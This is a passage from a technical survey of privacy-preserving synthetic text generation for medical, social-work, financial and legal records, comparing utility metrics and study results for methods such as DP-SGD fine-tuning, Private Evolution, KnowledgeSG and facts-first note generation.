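Micro-F1 pools all the predictions, so common labels dominate it. Macro-F1 averages the labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Suppose a model finds all 400 notes on high blood pressure, misses all eight on Fabry disease and makes no other mistakes. Its micro-F1 is 99%, but its macro-F1 is 50%.

### Subtracting the guessing score

The raw ratio flatters a bad copy, because a model can score quite well without learning anything. Suppose guessing scores 0.40, a model trained on real records scores 0.80, and one trained on the copy scores 0.60. The raw ratio is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. But the real records improved on guessing by 0.40 and the copy by only 0.20, so the copy kept half of their value:

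adjusted retained utility = (synthetic − guessing) / (real − guessing) = 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50

A synthetic copy that is no more useful than guessing would score 0.50 by the raw ratio and zero after adjustment. The guess should be the best one available, which is often to give every record the most common label. A copy that does worse than this gets a negative adjusted score. The adjusted score is unstable when the real records barely beat guessing, because the divisor is then small.

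### Separating synthesis from noise

A copy can lose utility because the generator writes poor imitations, or because of the noise added for privacy. A second copy made without noise (ε = ∞) separates the two:

real − private copy = (real − noise-free copy) + (noise-free copy − private copy)

The first bracket is the loss from synthesis and the second is the loss from noise. Liu and colleagues require this noise-free run for every method in ContinuousBench, along with a run on the real text and a run with no training. The run with no training shows how much the model already knew. The noise-free copy has no formal protection, so a hospital should make it only for measurement and keep it in-house.

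### Comparing and reading the texts

Other measures compare the two collections directly. MAUVE scores their overall similarity from 0 to 1. Researchers also compare how often different names and other entities appear, and how long the texts are, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(x) is the share of real texts with property x and Q(x) is the share of synthetic ones, one version is

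divergence = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and synthetic corpora is zero when each category of note makes up the same share of both. If half of a hospital's notes are long but only a tenth of the synthetic ones are, the divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. Two random halves of the real corpus also differ a little, and the divergence between them is the fair baseline for judging the synthetic corpus.

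None of these measures shows whether a note makes medical sense, so an expert has to read some of the notes. A language model's ratings are a poor substitute, since in the rewriting experiments they failed to predict how capable the downstream models would be. For rewritten notes, a reader can calculate fact precision, the share of claims in the new note that the original supports, and fact recall, the share of the original's claims that the new note keeps.

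### Five specialised collections

Sun, Zahid and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Generation of Domain-Specific Text*, tested DP-SGD fine-tuning with Yue and colleagues' recipe and AUG-PE, the text version of Private Evolution, on five collections. They used ε = 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and trained three classifiers on each synthetic copy.

Four of the tasks were to identify the biological hallmarks of cancer in research sentences, obesity and related conditions in hospital discharge summaries, side effects in patients' posts about drugs, and sentiment in financial news. The fifth was to classify asylum cases. The discharge summaries and patients' posts are available only under a data use agreement.

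At every ε from 0.5 to 4, the classifiers averaged around 50% of their real-data performance. On Yelp reviews at ε = 4, Yue and colleagues' classifier kept about 95% of its accuracy. Both figures are raw ratios, whereas the table gives the adjusted retained utility of the best classifier for each collection, calculated from the published scores.

| Collection | Records | Average tokens | Fine-tuning, no noise | Fine-tuning, ε = 4 | Private Evolution, no noise | Private Evolution, ε = 4 |
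| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer research | 10,301 | 37 | 76% | 13% | 16% | 5% |
| Discharge summaries | 620 | 1,985 | 14% | 0% | 13% | 22% |
| Drug side effects | 5,102 | 19 | 70% | 5% | 63% | 52% |
| Financial news | 3,876 | 30 | 93% | 54% | 45% | 46% |
| Asylum cases | 7,999 | 2,326 | 57% | −86% | 1% | 4% |
| Average | | | 62% | −3% | 28% | 26% |

The two methods lose most of their utility at different stages. Fine-tuning loses 38 points to synthesis and another 65 to noise. Private Evolution loses 72 points to synthesis but only two to noise at ε = 4, and its average is still 15% at ε = 0.5. A hospital that relaxed its privacy budget might therefore gain much utility with fine-tuning, but would gain little with Private Evolution.

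The asylum cases distort the average for fine-tuning at ε = 4. On these cases, training on real data beat guessing by only 17.6 F1 points, so a synthetic copy that fell 15 points below guessing scored −86%. Without the asylum cases, the average would be 18%.

MAUVE can also be a poor guide to usefulness in these collections. On the posts about side effects at ε = 4, the fine-tuned copy had a MAUVE score of 0.42 but kept 5% of the utility, while Private Evolution's copy had a score of 0.02 and kept 52%. Two examples at ε = 0.5 suggest why. The fine-tuned generator wrote "I have had a few side effects", which is short and casual like a real post but names no symptom. Private Evolution produced a long list of symptoms, from blurry vision to a dry throat, which doesn't read like a patient's post but gives a classifier more to learn from.

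### The same copies with new classifiers

The same team later released *SYNBENCH*, which covers these five collections and four more. It is only partly new evidence, because its MAUVE scores and length divergences on the shared collections match the earlier ones, so Sun and colleagues evidently reused the synthetic text. But they retrained each classifier three times, which changed one of the main results.

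In the first benchmark, the discharge summaries had the worst adjusted utility, which Sun and colleagues took as a sign that restricted-access data give a more realistic test. With the retrained classifiers, the noise-free fine-tuned copy of these summaries kept 53% to 91% of the utility instead of 14%. The collection has only 620 records, and one classifier trained on the real ones had an F1 of 77.9% with a margin of error of 43.5 points. In a separate comparison, text from the smallest generator scored higher with privacy noise (68% to 71%) than without it (58%). The 14% is therefore weak evidence about restricted records in general. But with privacy noise at ε = 4 or below, classifiers trained on the fine-tuned copies scored 47% to 58%, compared with 53% for guessing.

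The next table shows adjusted retained utility for three of the added collections, calculated from the published scores of one classifier for each. The hospital task was to sort diagnoses into 21 broad groups, and the financial tasks were again about sentiment.

| Collection | Fine-tuning, no noise | Fine-tuning, ε = 4 | Private Evolution, no noise | Private Evolution, ε = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
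| Discharge summaries from MIMIC | 76% | 46% | 51% | 52% |
| Long financial news stories | 78% | 26% | 11% | −5% |
| Financial tweets | 92% | 16% | 21% | 5% |

Fine-tuning came closer to matching real data for the tweets than for any other corpus. A classifier reached an F1 of 82.8% with the noise-free synthetic tweets and 84.3% with real ones. At ε = 4 it reached 68.5%, barely above the 65.6% it would get by always choosing the most common sentiment.

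The fourth addition was a set of European Union legal documents sorted by subject. One classifier scored 89.3% when trained on the real documents, 63.6% when trained on a copy that Private Evolution made without privacy noise, and 60.1% when trained on its copy at ε = 4, so most of the loss came from synthesis. On the asylum cases, no classifier trained on a private copy did significantly better than guessing, for any method or ε.

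Sun and colleagues also tested EPSVec, which steers a model with a noisy vector, and a diffusion model trained with DP-SGD. None of the four methods was consistently best. EPSVec produced the highest-scoring private copy, keeping 76% of the utility on the short financial news items, but it did far worse than guessing on the asylum cases. The diffusion model did best in some settings and returned empty or random strings in others.

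Larger generators generally produced more useful text without noise, but did not consistently do so when noise was added. The largest generator tested had eight billion parameters. Private Evolution can also use much stronger commercial models, so these results may understate how well it could perform now.

### Hospital and child-protection notes

In *Evaluating Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation in High-Stakes Domains*, Ramesh, Bauer and colleagues (2024) varied task difficulty within one field. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter generator on American hospital notes, with and without DP-SGD, and trained classifiers to assign the three, five or ten most common diagnosis codes.

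They did the same with notes by social workers and others in contact with families in a county's child-protection system. The classifier labelled each note with one of five kinds of contact, such as an investigation or a transport. The notes still contained names, which is rare in published research.

The third task was coreference, or working out which words refer to the same person or thing. A model can learn it only from text that uses "the mother", "she" and "Ms Doyle" consistently from one sentence to the next. Human labelling would have been too slow, so another model labelled both the real and the synthetic training text.

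All scores in the table are percentages, with macro-F1 for the diagnosis codes. They are not adjusted for guessing.

| Task | Real | No noise | ε = 8 | Lost to synthesis | Lost to noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 diagnosis codes | 90 | 87 | 85 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 diagnosis codes | 75 | 73 | 60 | 2 | 13 |
| 10 diagnosis codes | 67 | 61 | 40 | 6 | 21 |
| Type of child-protection note | 86 | 80 | 69 | 6 | 11 |
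| Coreference, hospital notes | 55.2 | 44.3 | 43.8 | 10.9 | 0.5 |
| Coreference, child-protection notes | 64.2 | 57.0 | 58.9 | 7.2 | −1.9 |

With ten codes, the same method loses 27 points, mostly to noise. Micro-F1 falls by only 16 points, so the less common codes must account for much of the loss. A hospital that tested only the three-code task might miss this and conclude that its copy was almost as good as the original.

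By contrast, the noise made almost no difference to coreference, because the generator already wrote incoherent text without it. This incoherence may be a weakness of small generators more than of synthetic text. When Ramesh and colleagues gave a seven-billion-parameter medical model a few real notes as examples, its synthetic notes led to a coreference score of 58.8%, higher than the score from real notes with the same machine labels. However, the scores for real hospital notes varied widely between runs, and the larger model's notes gave a macro-F1 of only 47% on the ten-code task.

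The child-protection notes were hard to imitate, even though they fell into only five categories. Ramesh and colleagues found that the link between a note's administrative label and its wording could be subtle, and thought that the generator often failed to reproduce it. Tightening the privacy budget from ε = 8 to ε = 4 lowered performance by another four points.

### Shorter and less varied text

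Noise also changes the writing itself. In *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, Çano and Habernal (2025) fine-tuned five models of up to 14 billion parameters on three collections: verbal autopsies (interviews about a death with someone who knew the deceased), book summaries, and Reddit posts about mental health.

The grammar score is 1 minus the number of errors per token, as counted by a checking program. The table gives average lengths and sentence-level grammar scores, with ranges for three of the models.

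| Collection | Tokens, real | Tokens, no noise | Tokens, ε = 1 | Grammar, real | Grammar, no noise | Grammar, ε = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbal autopsies | 180 | 184–203 | 31–105 | 0.69 | 0.60–0.68 | 0.52–0.60 |
| Book summaries | 495 | 410–516 | 164–196 | 0.26 | 0.23–0.25 | 0.15–0.17 |
| Mental-health posts | 142 | 144–153 | 62–84 | 0.62 | 0.54–0.59 | 0.44–0.53 |

Without noise, the synthetic texts were about as long as the real ones, but at ε = 1 they were between 44% and 83% shorter. (Çano and Habernal give the smallest drop as 77%, but their figures show that length fell by a factor of 1.77, a 44% drop.) A verbal autopsy of 31 tokens can include one or two symptoms but hardly the course of an illness.

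The grammar scores are cruder evidence. Even the real book summaries scored only 0.26, so the program was probably counting many things that a reader would not call errors. But the scores fell consistently with added noise, as did variety. In the book summaries, the share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.43–0.45 without noise to 0.31–0.34 at ε = 1.

### Where synthetic text does nearly as well

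These damaged texts were still good enough for one task, training classifiers to choose among 44 causes of death, such as malaria or drowning. A classifier trained on real verbal autopsies was 89% accurate. Classifiers trained on synthetic ones were 87% to 88% accurate without noise and 84% to 87% accurate at ε = 1. The 87% at ε = 1 came from the model that wrote only 31 tokens on average.

More than 95% of the interviews name the cause of death, so a classifier needs little more than that word. Book summaries almost never name their genre, and there were 227 possible genres. Genre classification accuracy fell from 47% with real summaries to 31–40% with synthetic summaries generated without noise, and to 9–10% at ε = 1. The tasks also differ in their number of categories, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the genre not being named.

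Experts can also design synthetic text around a single question. Gan, Barlow and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction*, wanted a model that reads a letter from an epilepsy clinic and reports how often the patient has seizures:

1. They edited ten real letters by hand to remove anything identifying.
2. GPT-5 wrote 500 ways of describing seizure frequency, and people labelled them and turned them into templates with variable numbers.
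3. GPT-5 wrote new letters around these descriptions.
4. GPT-5 then read each letter and worked out the frequency, and the researchers discarded the letter if the answer differed from the label.

Generating 15,099 synthetic letters cost about £300. Models trained only on these letters reached a micro-F1 of up to 0.79 on ten frequency categories and 0.86 on four broader ones. The test set was 300 real letters whose labels two senior clinicians had double-checked. Gan and colleagues report that these scores match or exceed those of models trained only on real letters.

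Some of the 0.86 score reflects how common one label was. "Unknown" was correct for 163 of the 300 test letters, so giving that answer every time would score 0.54. The synthetic training set was also ten times as large as the real one, which had 1,481 letters. The synthetic letters relied on what clinicians already knew about how people describe seizures and did not copy a private corpus, so this method would not work for a hospital hoping to pass on something it had not yet noticed in its records.

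Rewriting notes one at a time also works well for broad questions. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (Liu, Soni and Nguyen, 2026), three models of seven or eight billion parameters rephrased 4.6 million hospital notes. Classifiers trained and tested on the rephrased notes predicted deaths in hospital, readmission within 30 days and billing groups about as well as those that used the originals. This result does not show how well classifiers trained on rephrased notes would handle real ones. The rephrased notes also have no formal privacy guarantee.

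### Detailed coding and lost facts

The same rephrased notes did worse on a task with about 8,000 diagnosis codes, where micro-F1 fell by 4% to 10%. No privacy noise was added, so synthesis caused the entire loss.

In a check of more than 10,000 individual facts, Llama kept only 31% of the original facts when it rephrased notes of more than 2,000 words whole, although the original notes supported 90% of what it wrote. When it rephrased such notes in pieces of about 150 words, it kept 79% of the facts. The share of its output that the original supported fell slightly to 87%, because the model sometimes invented context when the real context was in another piece. Mistral lost much less when it rephrased long notes whole, keeping 72% of the facts, and it kept 78% when it worked in pieces. Working in pieces also closed much of the gap in coding.

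Another language model, Gemini 2.5, did this checking on a small sample of notes. One of the researchers, who has a background in medical informatics, also read some of the output. The models most often misread the clinical context. They also confused past and present conditions, mistook blood-pressure values for breathing rates, and made up names and dates where the originals had blanks.

Rephrased notes can still help when a hospital adds them to its real ones. When Liu, Soni and Nguyen did this for the coding task, micro-F1 on real notes rose only from 56.4% to 57.0% overall, but from 3.6% to 10.4% on the 391 codes that appeared ten times each. *A Multi-Agent Pipeline for Source-Grounded Synthetic Note Generation from Longitudinal Structured EHR* (2026) reports a similar gain for medical procedure codes. A model trained on 100 real notes had a micro-F1 of 4.8%, the same as with no training,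 and adding synthetic notes raised this to 9.8%. Both gains are large in relative terms, but a model that scores around 10% is still far too inaccurate to use.

### Unequal losses between patients

Ramesh and colleagues also checked whether the ten-code classifiers missed diagnoses more often in some groups of patients. They added up the differences between each group's false-negative rate and the overall rate. A total of zero would mean that every group had the same rate.

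| Training notes | Racial and ethnic groups | Men and women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Synthetic, no noise | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Synthetic, ε = 8 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| Synthetic, written from examples in a prompt | 0.49 | 0.04 |

The racial gap was already large with real notes and grew by half at ε = 8, while the gap between men and women stayed small. Noise cannot be the only cause, because notes written from examples in a prompt, with no added noise, widened the racial gap almost as much. Liu, Soni and Nguyen found no significant change in fairness with their rephrased notes, but they looked only at deaths and readmissions, where the notes had lost little utility. They also compared only white with non-white patients, which could hide a loss confined to one smaller group. A hospital that serves such a group should calculate retained utility for that group separately.

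## When the generator does not know the field

A synthetic copy can lose much of its value before anyone adds noise for privacy. On the five specialised collections that Sun and colleagues tested first, fine-tuned generators lost 38 points of adjusted utility from synthesis alone. One cause is that a general language model learns the form of expert text much more easily than its substance. Almost all discharge letters share headings, abbreviations and clipped sentences, but only a handful may contain the link between a rare disease and its treatment.

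Suppose a generator must continue the words "Fabry disease. Takes". A model that has learned how the disease is treated gives a high probability to migalastat. One that hasn't will favour drugs that often follow "Takes" in clinical notes, such as ramipril or metformin. The finished note has the right layout and names real drugs, so only a specialist would notice the mistake. If a note contains ten details that depend on this kind of specialist knowledge, and the generator gets each one right 90% of the time, independently, only 35% of its notes (0.9^10) will be free of such errors.

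In *KnowledgeSG*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) compare this to asking a kindergarten pupil to write a new calculus question after seeing a few examples. They used models from 2023 to try to measure and solve the problem.

### The Gap Ratio

Wang and colleagues define the Gap Ratio as a local model's score on a benchmark divided by GPT-4's score on the same benchmark. Their local model was the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They expect poor synthetic text in fields where the ratio is below 0.5, a threshold they chose by judgement.

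| Benchmark | Subject | Local model | Reference model | Gap Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | General | 1,037 | 1,189 | 0.87 |
| MT-Bench | General | 6.27 | 8.96 | 0.70 |
| MMLU | General | 45.8 | 86.4 | 0.53 |
| Financial PhraseBank | Sentiment of financial news | 0.390 | 0.833 | 0.47 |
| PubMedQA | Medical research questions | 7.2 | 63.9 | 0.11 |

The three general benchmarks average 0.70, and both specialised benchmarks fall below that average. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the general scores come from the chat version of Llama 2 and the specialised scores come from the base version, which was not trained to follow instructions. The reference for PubMedQA is ChatGPT because there was no GPT-4 score.

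PubMedQA's questions have three answers (yes, no or maybe), so guessing would score about 33%. A score of 7.2% therefore suggests that the model failed to answer in the required form, not just that it lacked medical knowledge. After training on only 500 conversations between patients and doctors, the same model scored 41%.

The ratio also does not correct for guessing. MMLU offers four answers per question, so random guessing scores about 25%. Subtracting this from both scores gives (45.8 − 25)/(86.4 − 25), or 0.34, which would put a general benchmark below the threshold too. The idea that a generator needs to understand its material is sensible, but these ratios are weak evidence of how much worse the problem is in specialised fields.

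Training on the synthetic text gives better evidence. With no extra training, Llama 2 classified 46% of the sentences in Financial PhraseBank correctly. After training on text from a DP-SGD generator built as Kurakin and colleagues describe, its accuracy fell to 31%. Five other ordinary synthesis methods also left it below 46%. Three of these added no noise, so noise cannot be the whole explanation. Training on 500 real records raised accuracy to 75%.

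The 46% may be slightly too high because Wang and colleagues counted any unclear answer as "neutral", and the untrained model gave many unclear answers. On another financial test, where most sentences were neutral, this rule gave the model a misleadingly high accuracy of 82%.

### An expert model on a server

KnowledgeSG adds a second model that already knows the field. A hospital would use it as follows:

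1. The hospital fine-tunes a small general model on its records with DP-SGD at ε = 8, using LoRA.
2. It sends the LoRA matrices, a file of about 33 megabytes, to a server that has a copy of the same general model. The records stay at the hospital.
3. The server combines the two and prompts the resulting model to write new instructions, such as questions that a patient might ask.
4. An expert model discards questions that don't belong to its field. Another filter removes questions worded too much like a private record.
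5. The expert answers the remaining questions.
6. The server trains the hospital's model on these questions and answers, without noise, and sends it back.

The privately trained model influences only the topics of the questions. The expert supplies the answers, which contain most of the specialist knowledge.

The formal guarantee is weaker than ε = 8 alone would imply. Wang and colleagues set δ to one divided by the number of records (1/500 if they counted the training sample), but the usual advice is to keep δ well below one divided by the number of records. The wording filter in step 4 also compares the synthetic questions with the private records, so it doesn't count as post-processing.

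An optional step protects the file in transit. The hospital and the server first train the general model on the same 50 public examples, so an eavesdropper who intercepts the LoRA matrices has the wrong model to combine them with. In a test on financial sentiment, the eavesdropper's model was 42% accurate and the finished one 78%. However, a model trained only with DP-SGD had exactly the same scores as the eavesdropper's, so the test may show only that the matrices were of little use before the expert's help.

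### Testing KnowledgeSG's results

The medical experiment used conversations between patients and doctors from the website HealthCareMagic, with AlpaCare as the expert. Wang and colleagues replaced the names with unusual invented ones that Llama 2 was unlikely to have seen. An attacker then tried to pick each missing name from a list of 64. The attacker succeeded 97.13% of the time against a model trained on the real conversations and 0.87% of the time against KnowledgeSG's model, compared with the 1.56% expected from guessing.

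This is much better than training with real records, but no better than other synthetic data. The attacker's success rate against the six other synthesis methods was between 1.07% and 5.47%. The test covers only names, so it would not detect a patient's recognisable story.

GPT-3.5 judged the quality of each model's answers to medical questions by comparing them with answers from four commercial models. The table shows each model's average win rate in these comparisons, along with accuracy on Financial PhraseBank, for which the expert was FinGPT.

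| Training data | Medical win rate | Financial accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.081 | 46% |
| 500 real records | 0.255 | 75% |
| Questions and answers from the privately trained model, written together | 0.190 | 31% |
| Questions from the privately trained model, which then answers them itself | 0.153 | 30% |
| KnowledgeSG | 0.562 | 78% |
| The expert model, used directly | 0.536 | 88% |

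KnowledgeSG more than doubled the medical win rate achieved by training on real data, but most of the gain came from the expert model, AlpaCare. The win rate was 0.153 when the privately trained model answered its own questions and 0.562 when AlpaCare filtered and answered them. That increase accounts for 85% of the improvement over the untrained model. A hospital using AlpaCare alone would have reached 0.536 without using any patient records.

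The experiment did not have the expert answer questions from a model that had never trained on the private records, so we can't tell how much those records added. The closest comparison is a test on school mathematics, where Wang and colleagues left out the private training and used a mathematical expert. The resulting model solved 34% of problems, compared with 21% after training on real examples and 14% when the general model wrote its own answers. The method therefore works well without private fine-tuning, although the general model did see example problems in its prompt.

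The main comparison may also understate the value of real data, because it used only 500 of the roughly 100,000 conversations in the HealthCareMagic collection. In a separate run with 3,000, the win rate rose from 0.325 to 0.391 for real data and from 0.708 to 0.757 for KnowledgeSG. The gap remained at that size, but nobody tested the full collection.

The judge may also have preferred the expert's style to the brief replies that doctors typed on a website. On three sets of medical exam and research questions, where style matters less, KnowledgeSG averaged 38%, compared with 31% for real data. On one of these, MedMCQA, KnowledgeSG scored 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

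The financial result is also weaker because the supposedly private records came from FinGPT's own project, so the expert model had probably trained on them. A hospital's expert model would not have trained on unpublished notes. For medicine, Wang and colleagues repeated the test with conversations released six months after the models, and KnowledgeSG again won about twice as often as real data.

### A later test, and a reward model instead of an expert

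*RewardDS* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) retested KnowledgeSG with newer models from the Qwen2.5 family. The generator had half a billion parameters and the downstream model had seven billion. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many words a model's answer shares with the real one.

| Training data | Medical answers | Financial answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21.6 | 23.9 |
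| Questions and answers from a DP-SGD generator | 16.2 | 15.0 |
| KnowledgeSG | 20.3 | 24.1 |
| RewardDS | 27.8 | 24.4 |

KnowledgeSG did slightly worse than no training on the medical questions and barely better on the financial ones. This suggests that its advantage depends on having a weak model to improve. The test doesn't refute the earlier result, because a rival method's developers ran it and ROUGE penalises correct answers that use different words. Synthetic data from the small DP-SGD generator again made the downstream model worse, even though that model was much better than Llama 2.

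RewardDS is designed to judge quality using the private records instead of an outside expert. The hospital trains two small models with DP-SGD, a generator and a reward model. The reward model learns to score real answers, or the trained generator's, above those of an untrained model. The generator then writes several answers to each synthetic question, and RewardDS keeps those with the highest rewards. The downstream model rewrites the others, using the generator's comments on the best and worst attempts.

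The medical score fell from 27.8 to 20.4 without the filtering and to 22.7 without the rewriting, so both were necessary. But training two models at ε = 8 gives a total of ε = 16, which is a very weak privacy guarantee. The reward model also learns what real answers look like, not whether they are medically correct.

### Choosing the facts before writing

Another remedy is to give the generator the facts so that it never has to invent them. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* describes an approach in which "the source defines the intended facts and the generator realizes them in language". A hospital would first write a list of facts about an invented patient, then ask a model to turn the list into a note.

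Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, applied this to social work. Their private corpus was 62,901 notes on 1,681 clients of an American agency that helps people with housing. Case notes are hard to imitate one at a time because much of their value lies in the sequence, such as whether a referral led to a flat or a client disappeared for six months. The method has five steps:

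1. A program removes identifiers, and a language model on the researchers' own machines turns each note into a form with 40 fields, such as housing status, services provided and next steps.
2. The researchers estimate how common each entry is, which entries occur together, and how a client's entries change from one note to the next.
3. A sampler uses these estimates to invent new clients and fill in a series of forms for each.
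4. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 writes a note from each form. It also receives the client's earlier notes and some redacted real notes as examples of style.
5. The researchers check the result for copied text.

The plan resembles ACTG's, in which a private table of attributes guides the writing, but Lin and colleagues add no noise to their estimates and offer no formal privacy guarantee. They also sent OpenAI text from a pool of 146 redacted real notes, after a manual check found no remaining identifiers. No synthetic note shared more than eight consecutive tokens with the real notes used as its examples. One of the 87 invented clients (1.1%) had a broad profile that matched exactly one real client. When the researchers checked real clients against one another in the same way, the rate was 4.4%.

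The finished corpus contains 3,137 notes. To measure its utility, Lin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on it to identify a client's most urgent need from 18 options. They compared this classifier with one trained on notes from what they call direct prompting, in which GPT-5.2 wrote from a one-line description of a scenario.

| Training notes | Number | Macro-F1 on real notes | Retained utility |
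| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 30,216 | 0.528 | 100% |
| Facts first | 1,895 | 0.438 | 83% |
| Direct prompting | 162 | 0.267 | 51% |
| Facts first, cut to equal size | 162 | 0.295 | 56% |
| Direct prompting, same repeated tests | 162 | 0.269 | 51% |

These are raw ratios, but always choosing the most common need scores only 0.026, so adjusting for guessing changes them little. The difference in the number of notes matters much more. With 162 notes each, the facts-first method's advantage shrank from 32 percentage points to five. That remaining advantage is small but probably real, since it appeared in all ten repeated tests. Direct prompting can produce thousands of notes cheaply, and the experiment doesn't show how useful a larger set would be.

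Direct prompting also lacked real examples of style, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of the sampled facts from that of the examples.

Other choices affect the 83% too. With a small neural network as the classifier, the facts-first notes retained 62% of the utility. The correct answers came from the same local model that had filled in the forms, which could favour synthetic notes based on those forms. One of the researchers therefore labelled 250 real notes by hand and agreed with the model on 69%. Against the hand labels, the facts-first notes retained 84% of the utility and the directly prompted ones 65%, a smaller gap than in the main result.

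### What the sampled facts leave out

The synthetic clients cover only a small part of the agency's real caseload. Lin and colleagues count a real client as covered if some synthetic client is at least as similar to them as a real client's nearest neighbour typically is. Among people with more than one note, 54 synthetic clients covered 4.3% of the real ones, while 54 randomly chosen real clients covered 18.6% of the rest. The gap was much smaller for people with a single note, at 26.3% and 31.7%, so the sampler performs worst on the long histories that make case notes valuable.

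Its forms also leave out much of the coordination that social workers do. About 42% of real notes record contact with someone other than the client, such as a landlord or doctor, compared with 7% of synthetic ones. Next steps appear in 42% of real notes and 16% of synthetic ones. A model that writes better than GPT-5.2 could not fix this, because the input lacked those facts.

An improved sampler raised coverage by about four percentage points in a follow-up test with 200 synthetic clients, but it did not consistently make downstream models better.

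Rare needs were easier to add. The classifier trained on synthetic notes at first found none of the eight test notes about childcare, and 58% as many domestic violence cases as one trained on real notes. Lin and colleagues then generated 30 more clients, most with one of these two needs. The classifier now found as many childcare cases as the one trained on real notes, and 74% as many domestic violence cases. Overall retained utility stayed at 83%, and eight childcare notes are too few to establish a reliable rate. Still, a data holder can use a facts-first method to target a known gap without retraining anything.

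Eight social workers reviewed some of the notes. All eight thought the form's fields suited their work, and seven preferred a detailed set of synthetic notes to a briefer one. All eight would use the notes to train new staff, but none would use them in work with real clients.

The social workers found mistakes that a general reader would probably miss. One synthetic note referred a client to a rapid rehousing programme without the assessment that should come first. Another described a client dealing with identity paperwork during an acute episode. The social workers were less good at spotting synthetic notes by their style. Each classified one real and two synthetic notes, and together they were right 15 times out of 24. Seven of the eight mistook a short synthetic note for a real one. Several said that polished writing reveals a machine author, but this doesn't help with short, clipped notes.

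### Facts that the writer adds

A model given the facts can still add others. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (Lehmann and Werthebach, 2026) describes German discharge letters made for testing programs that remove identifiers. The researchers sampled each patient's details from prepared lists, without using private records, and had Gemini 3.7 Flash write a letter with placeholders where the identifiers belonged. A program then filled in the placeholders, so the researchers knew where each identifier was.

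Lehmann and Werthebach told the model to use only the placeholders it was given, but a second language model found 88 unplanned identifiers in 75 of the 1,150 letters. The most common were ages, which the first model usually made up when the sampled details did not include one. The researchers discarded these letters, along with others that failed automatic checks, and kept 1,019.

Lehmann and Werthebach could check identifiers this way because they had a complete list of the permitted ones. Clinical claims are harder to check because a natural-sounding letter contains many details that no form lists. They say they aimed for plausible-looking letters rather than deep clinical validity. Such letters are good enough to test whether a program finds names, but not to teach a model which treatment follows which diagnosis.

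Lin and colleagues had the same difficulty. A language model judged that their notes expressed 92% of the concrete facts on the forms, such as housing status, and contradicted 4% of all the entries. The check didn't cover claims that went beyond the forms, and nobody reviewed the model's judgements by hand.

### Whether a stronger generator is enough

Current models know far more medicine, law and finance than Llama 2 did, so they should make fewer basic mistakes. But studies from 2025 and 2026 show that a larger generator does not always produce better training data. Much depends on how much of the content the generator has to supply itself.

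When the task is to reword ordinary web text, using a larger generator soon stops helping. The generator is given the content, and everyday content takes little expertise to understand. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, found that text from an eight-billion-parameter generator was more useful than text from a three-billion one, but that 70 billion parameters brought no further gain and sometimes did worse. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found an even lower limit. Models trained on text from a one-billion-parameter generator averaged 15.3 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 14.8 for a generator 27 times as large.

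*Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) used synthetic text to teach a model the contents of a set of documents. A 70-billion-parameter generator made synthetic documents more useful per training token but did not meaningfully improve synthetic questions and answers. This may be because a question and answer can restate a single fact from the source, whereas a new document has to connect several.

Stronger generators have a larger advantage on specialised material. *Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs* (2025) describes one model that writes questions about medical images and another that checks the questions. More capable pairs consistently led to more accurate downstream models, and a more capable checker was also associated with higher accuracy.

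Among strong models, the choice of generator may matter less than the instructions it is given. *Optimsyn* (2026) improves the written criteria that guide a generator by estimating how much the resulting examples help the downstream model. In medicine and the humanities, training the downstream model on these examples improved its results on nearly all benchmarks, whether the generator was Qwen3-235B, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

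Good sources do not guarantee good training data either. In *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) had different systems write training questions and answers from the same public textbooks. They then trained models on a general set of instructions, with and without this added material. The added material often made the models worse, whether it came from a single prompt, a fixed workflow or an AI agent.

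Some systems did much better. An agent with reusable rules for covering the source, formatting the examples and checking them raised one model's financial score by nearly 20 points. No approach was best in every field. Liang and colleagues also tried to predict, before training, which datasets would help. Their best measure worked fairly well in medicine, but none of the measures they tested worked well in finance or law. A bank or law firm would therefore have to train a model on its synthetic data to find out whether the data helps.

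*DataFoundry* (2026) describes a system that uses GPT-5.6 Sol and repeatedly revises its own procedure for preparing data. Training on its data raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average score from 74.5 to 78.6 in law and from 36.3 to 46.0 in medicine. The best competing generator came within 1.4 points in law and 2.2 in medicine. These results are good evidence that a current model can turn specialist sources into useful training data, but *DataPrep-Bench*'s textbooks are public, so they don't show how well the same systems would handle confidential notes.

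There is less evidence on generators trained for a particular field. Ramesh and colleagues' medical model was larger than the generator they compared it with and used real notes as examples, so their mixed results do not isolate the effect of its medical training. None of the studies cited here compares a specialist generator with a general one of the same size on the same private records.

A generator with perfect medical knowledge could correct a note that pairs Fabry disease with the wrong drug, but it would not know about an unpublished side effect reported by one hospital's patients. Facts specific to one hospital have to come from its private records. Noise-free copies in ContinuousBench score highly, which shows that a generator can learn such facts from the records when no noise is added. A lack of expertise therefore explains only part of the loss.

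## When privacy noise removes rare facts

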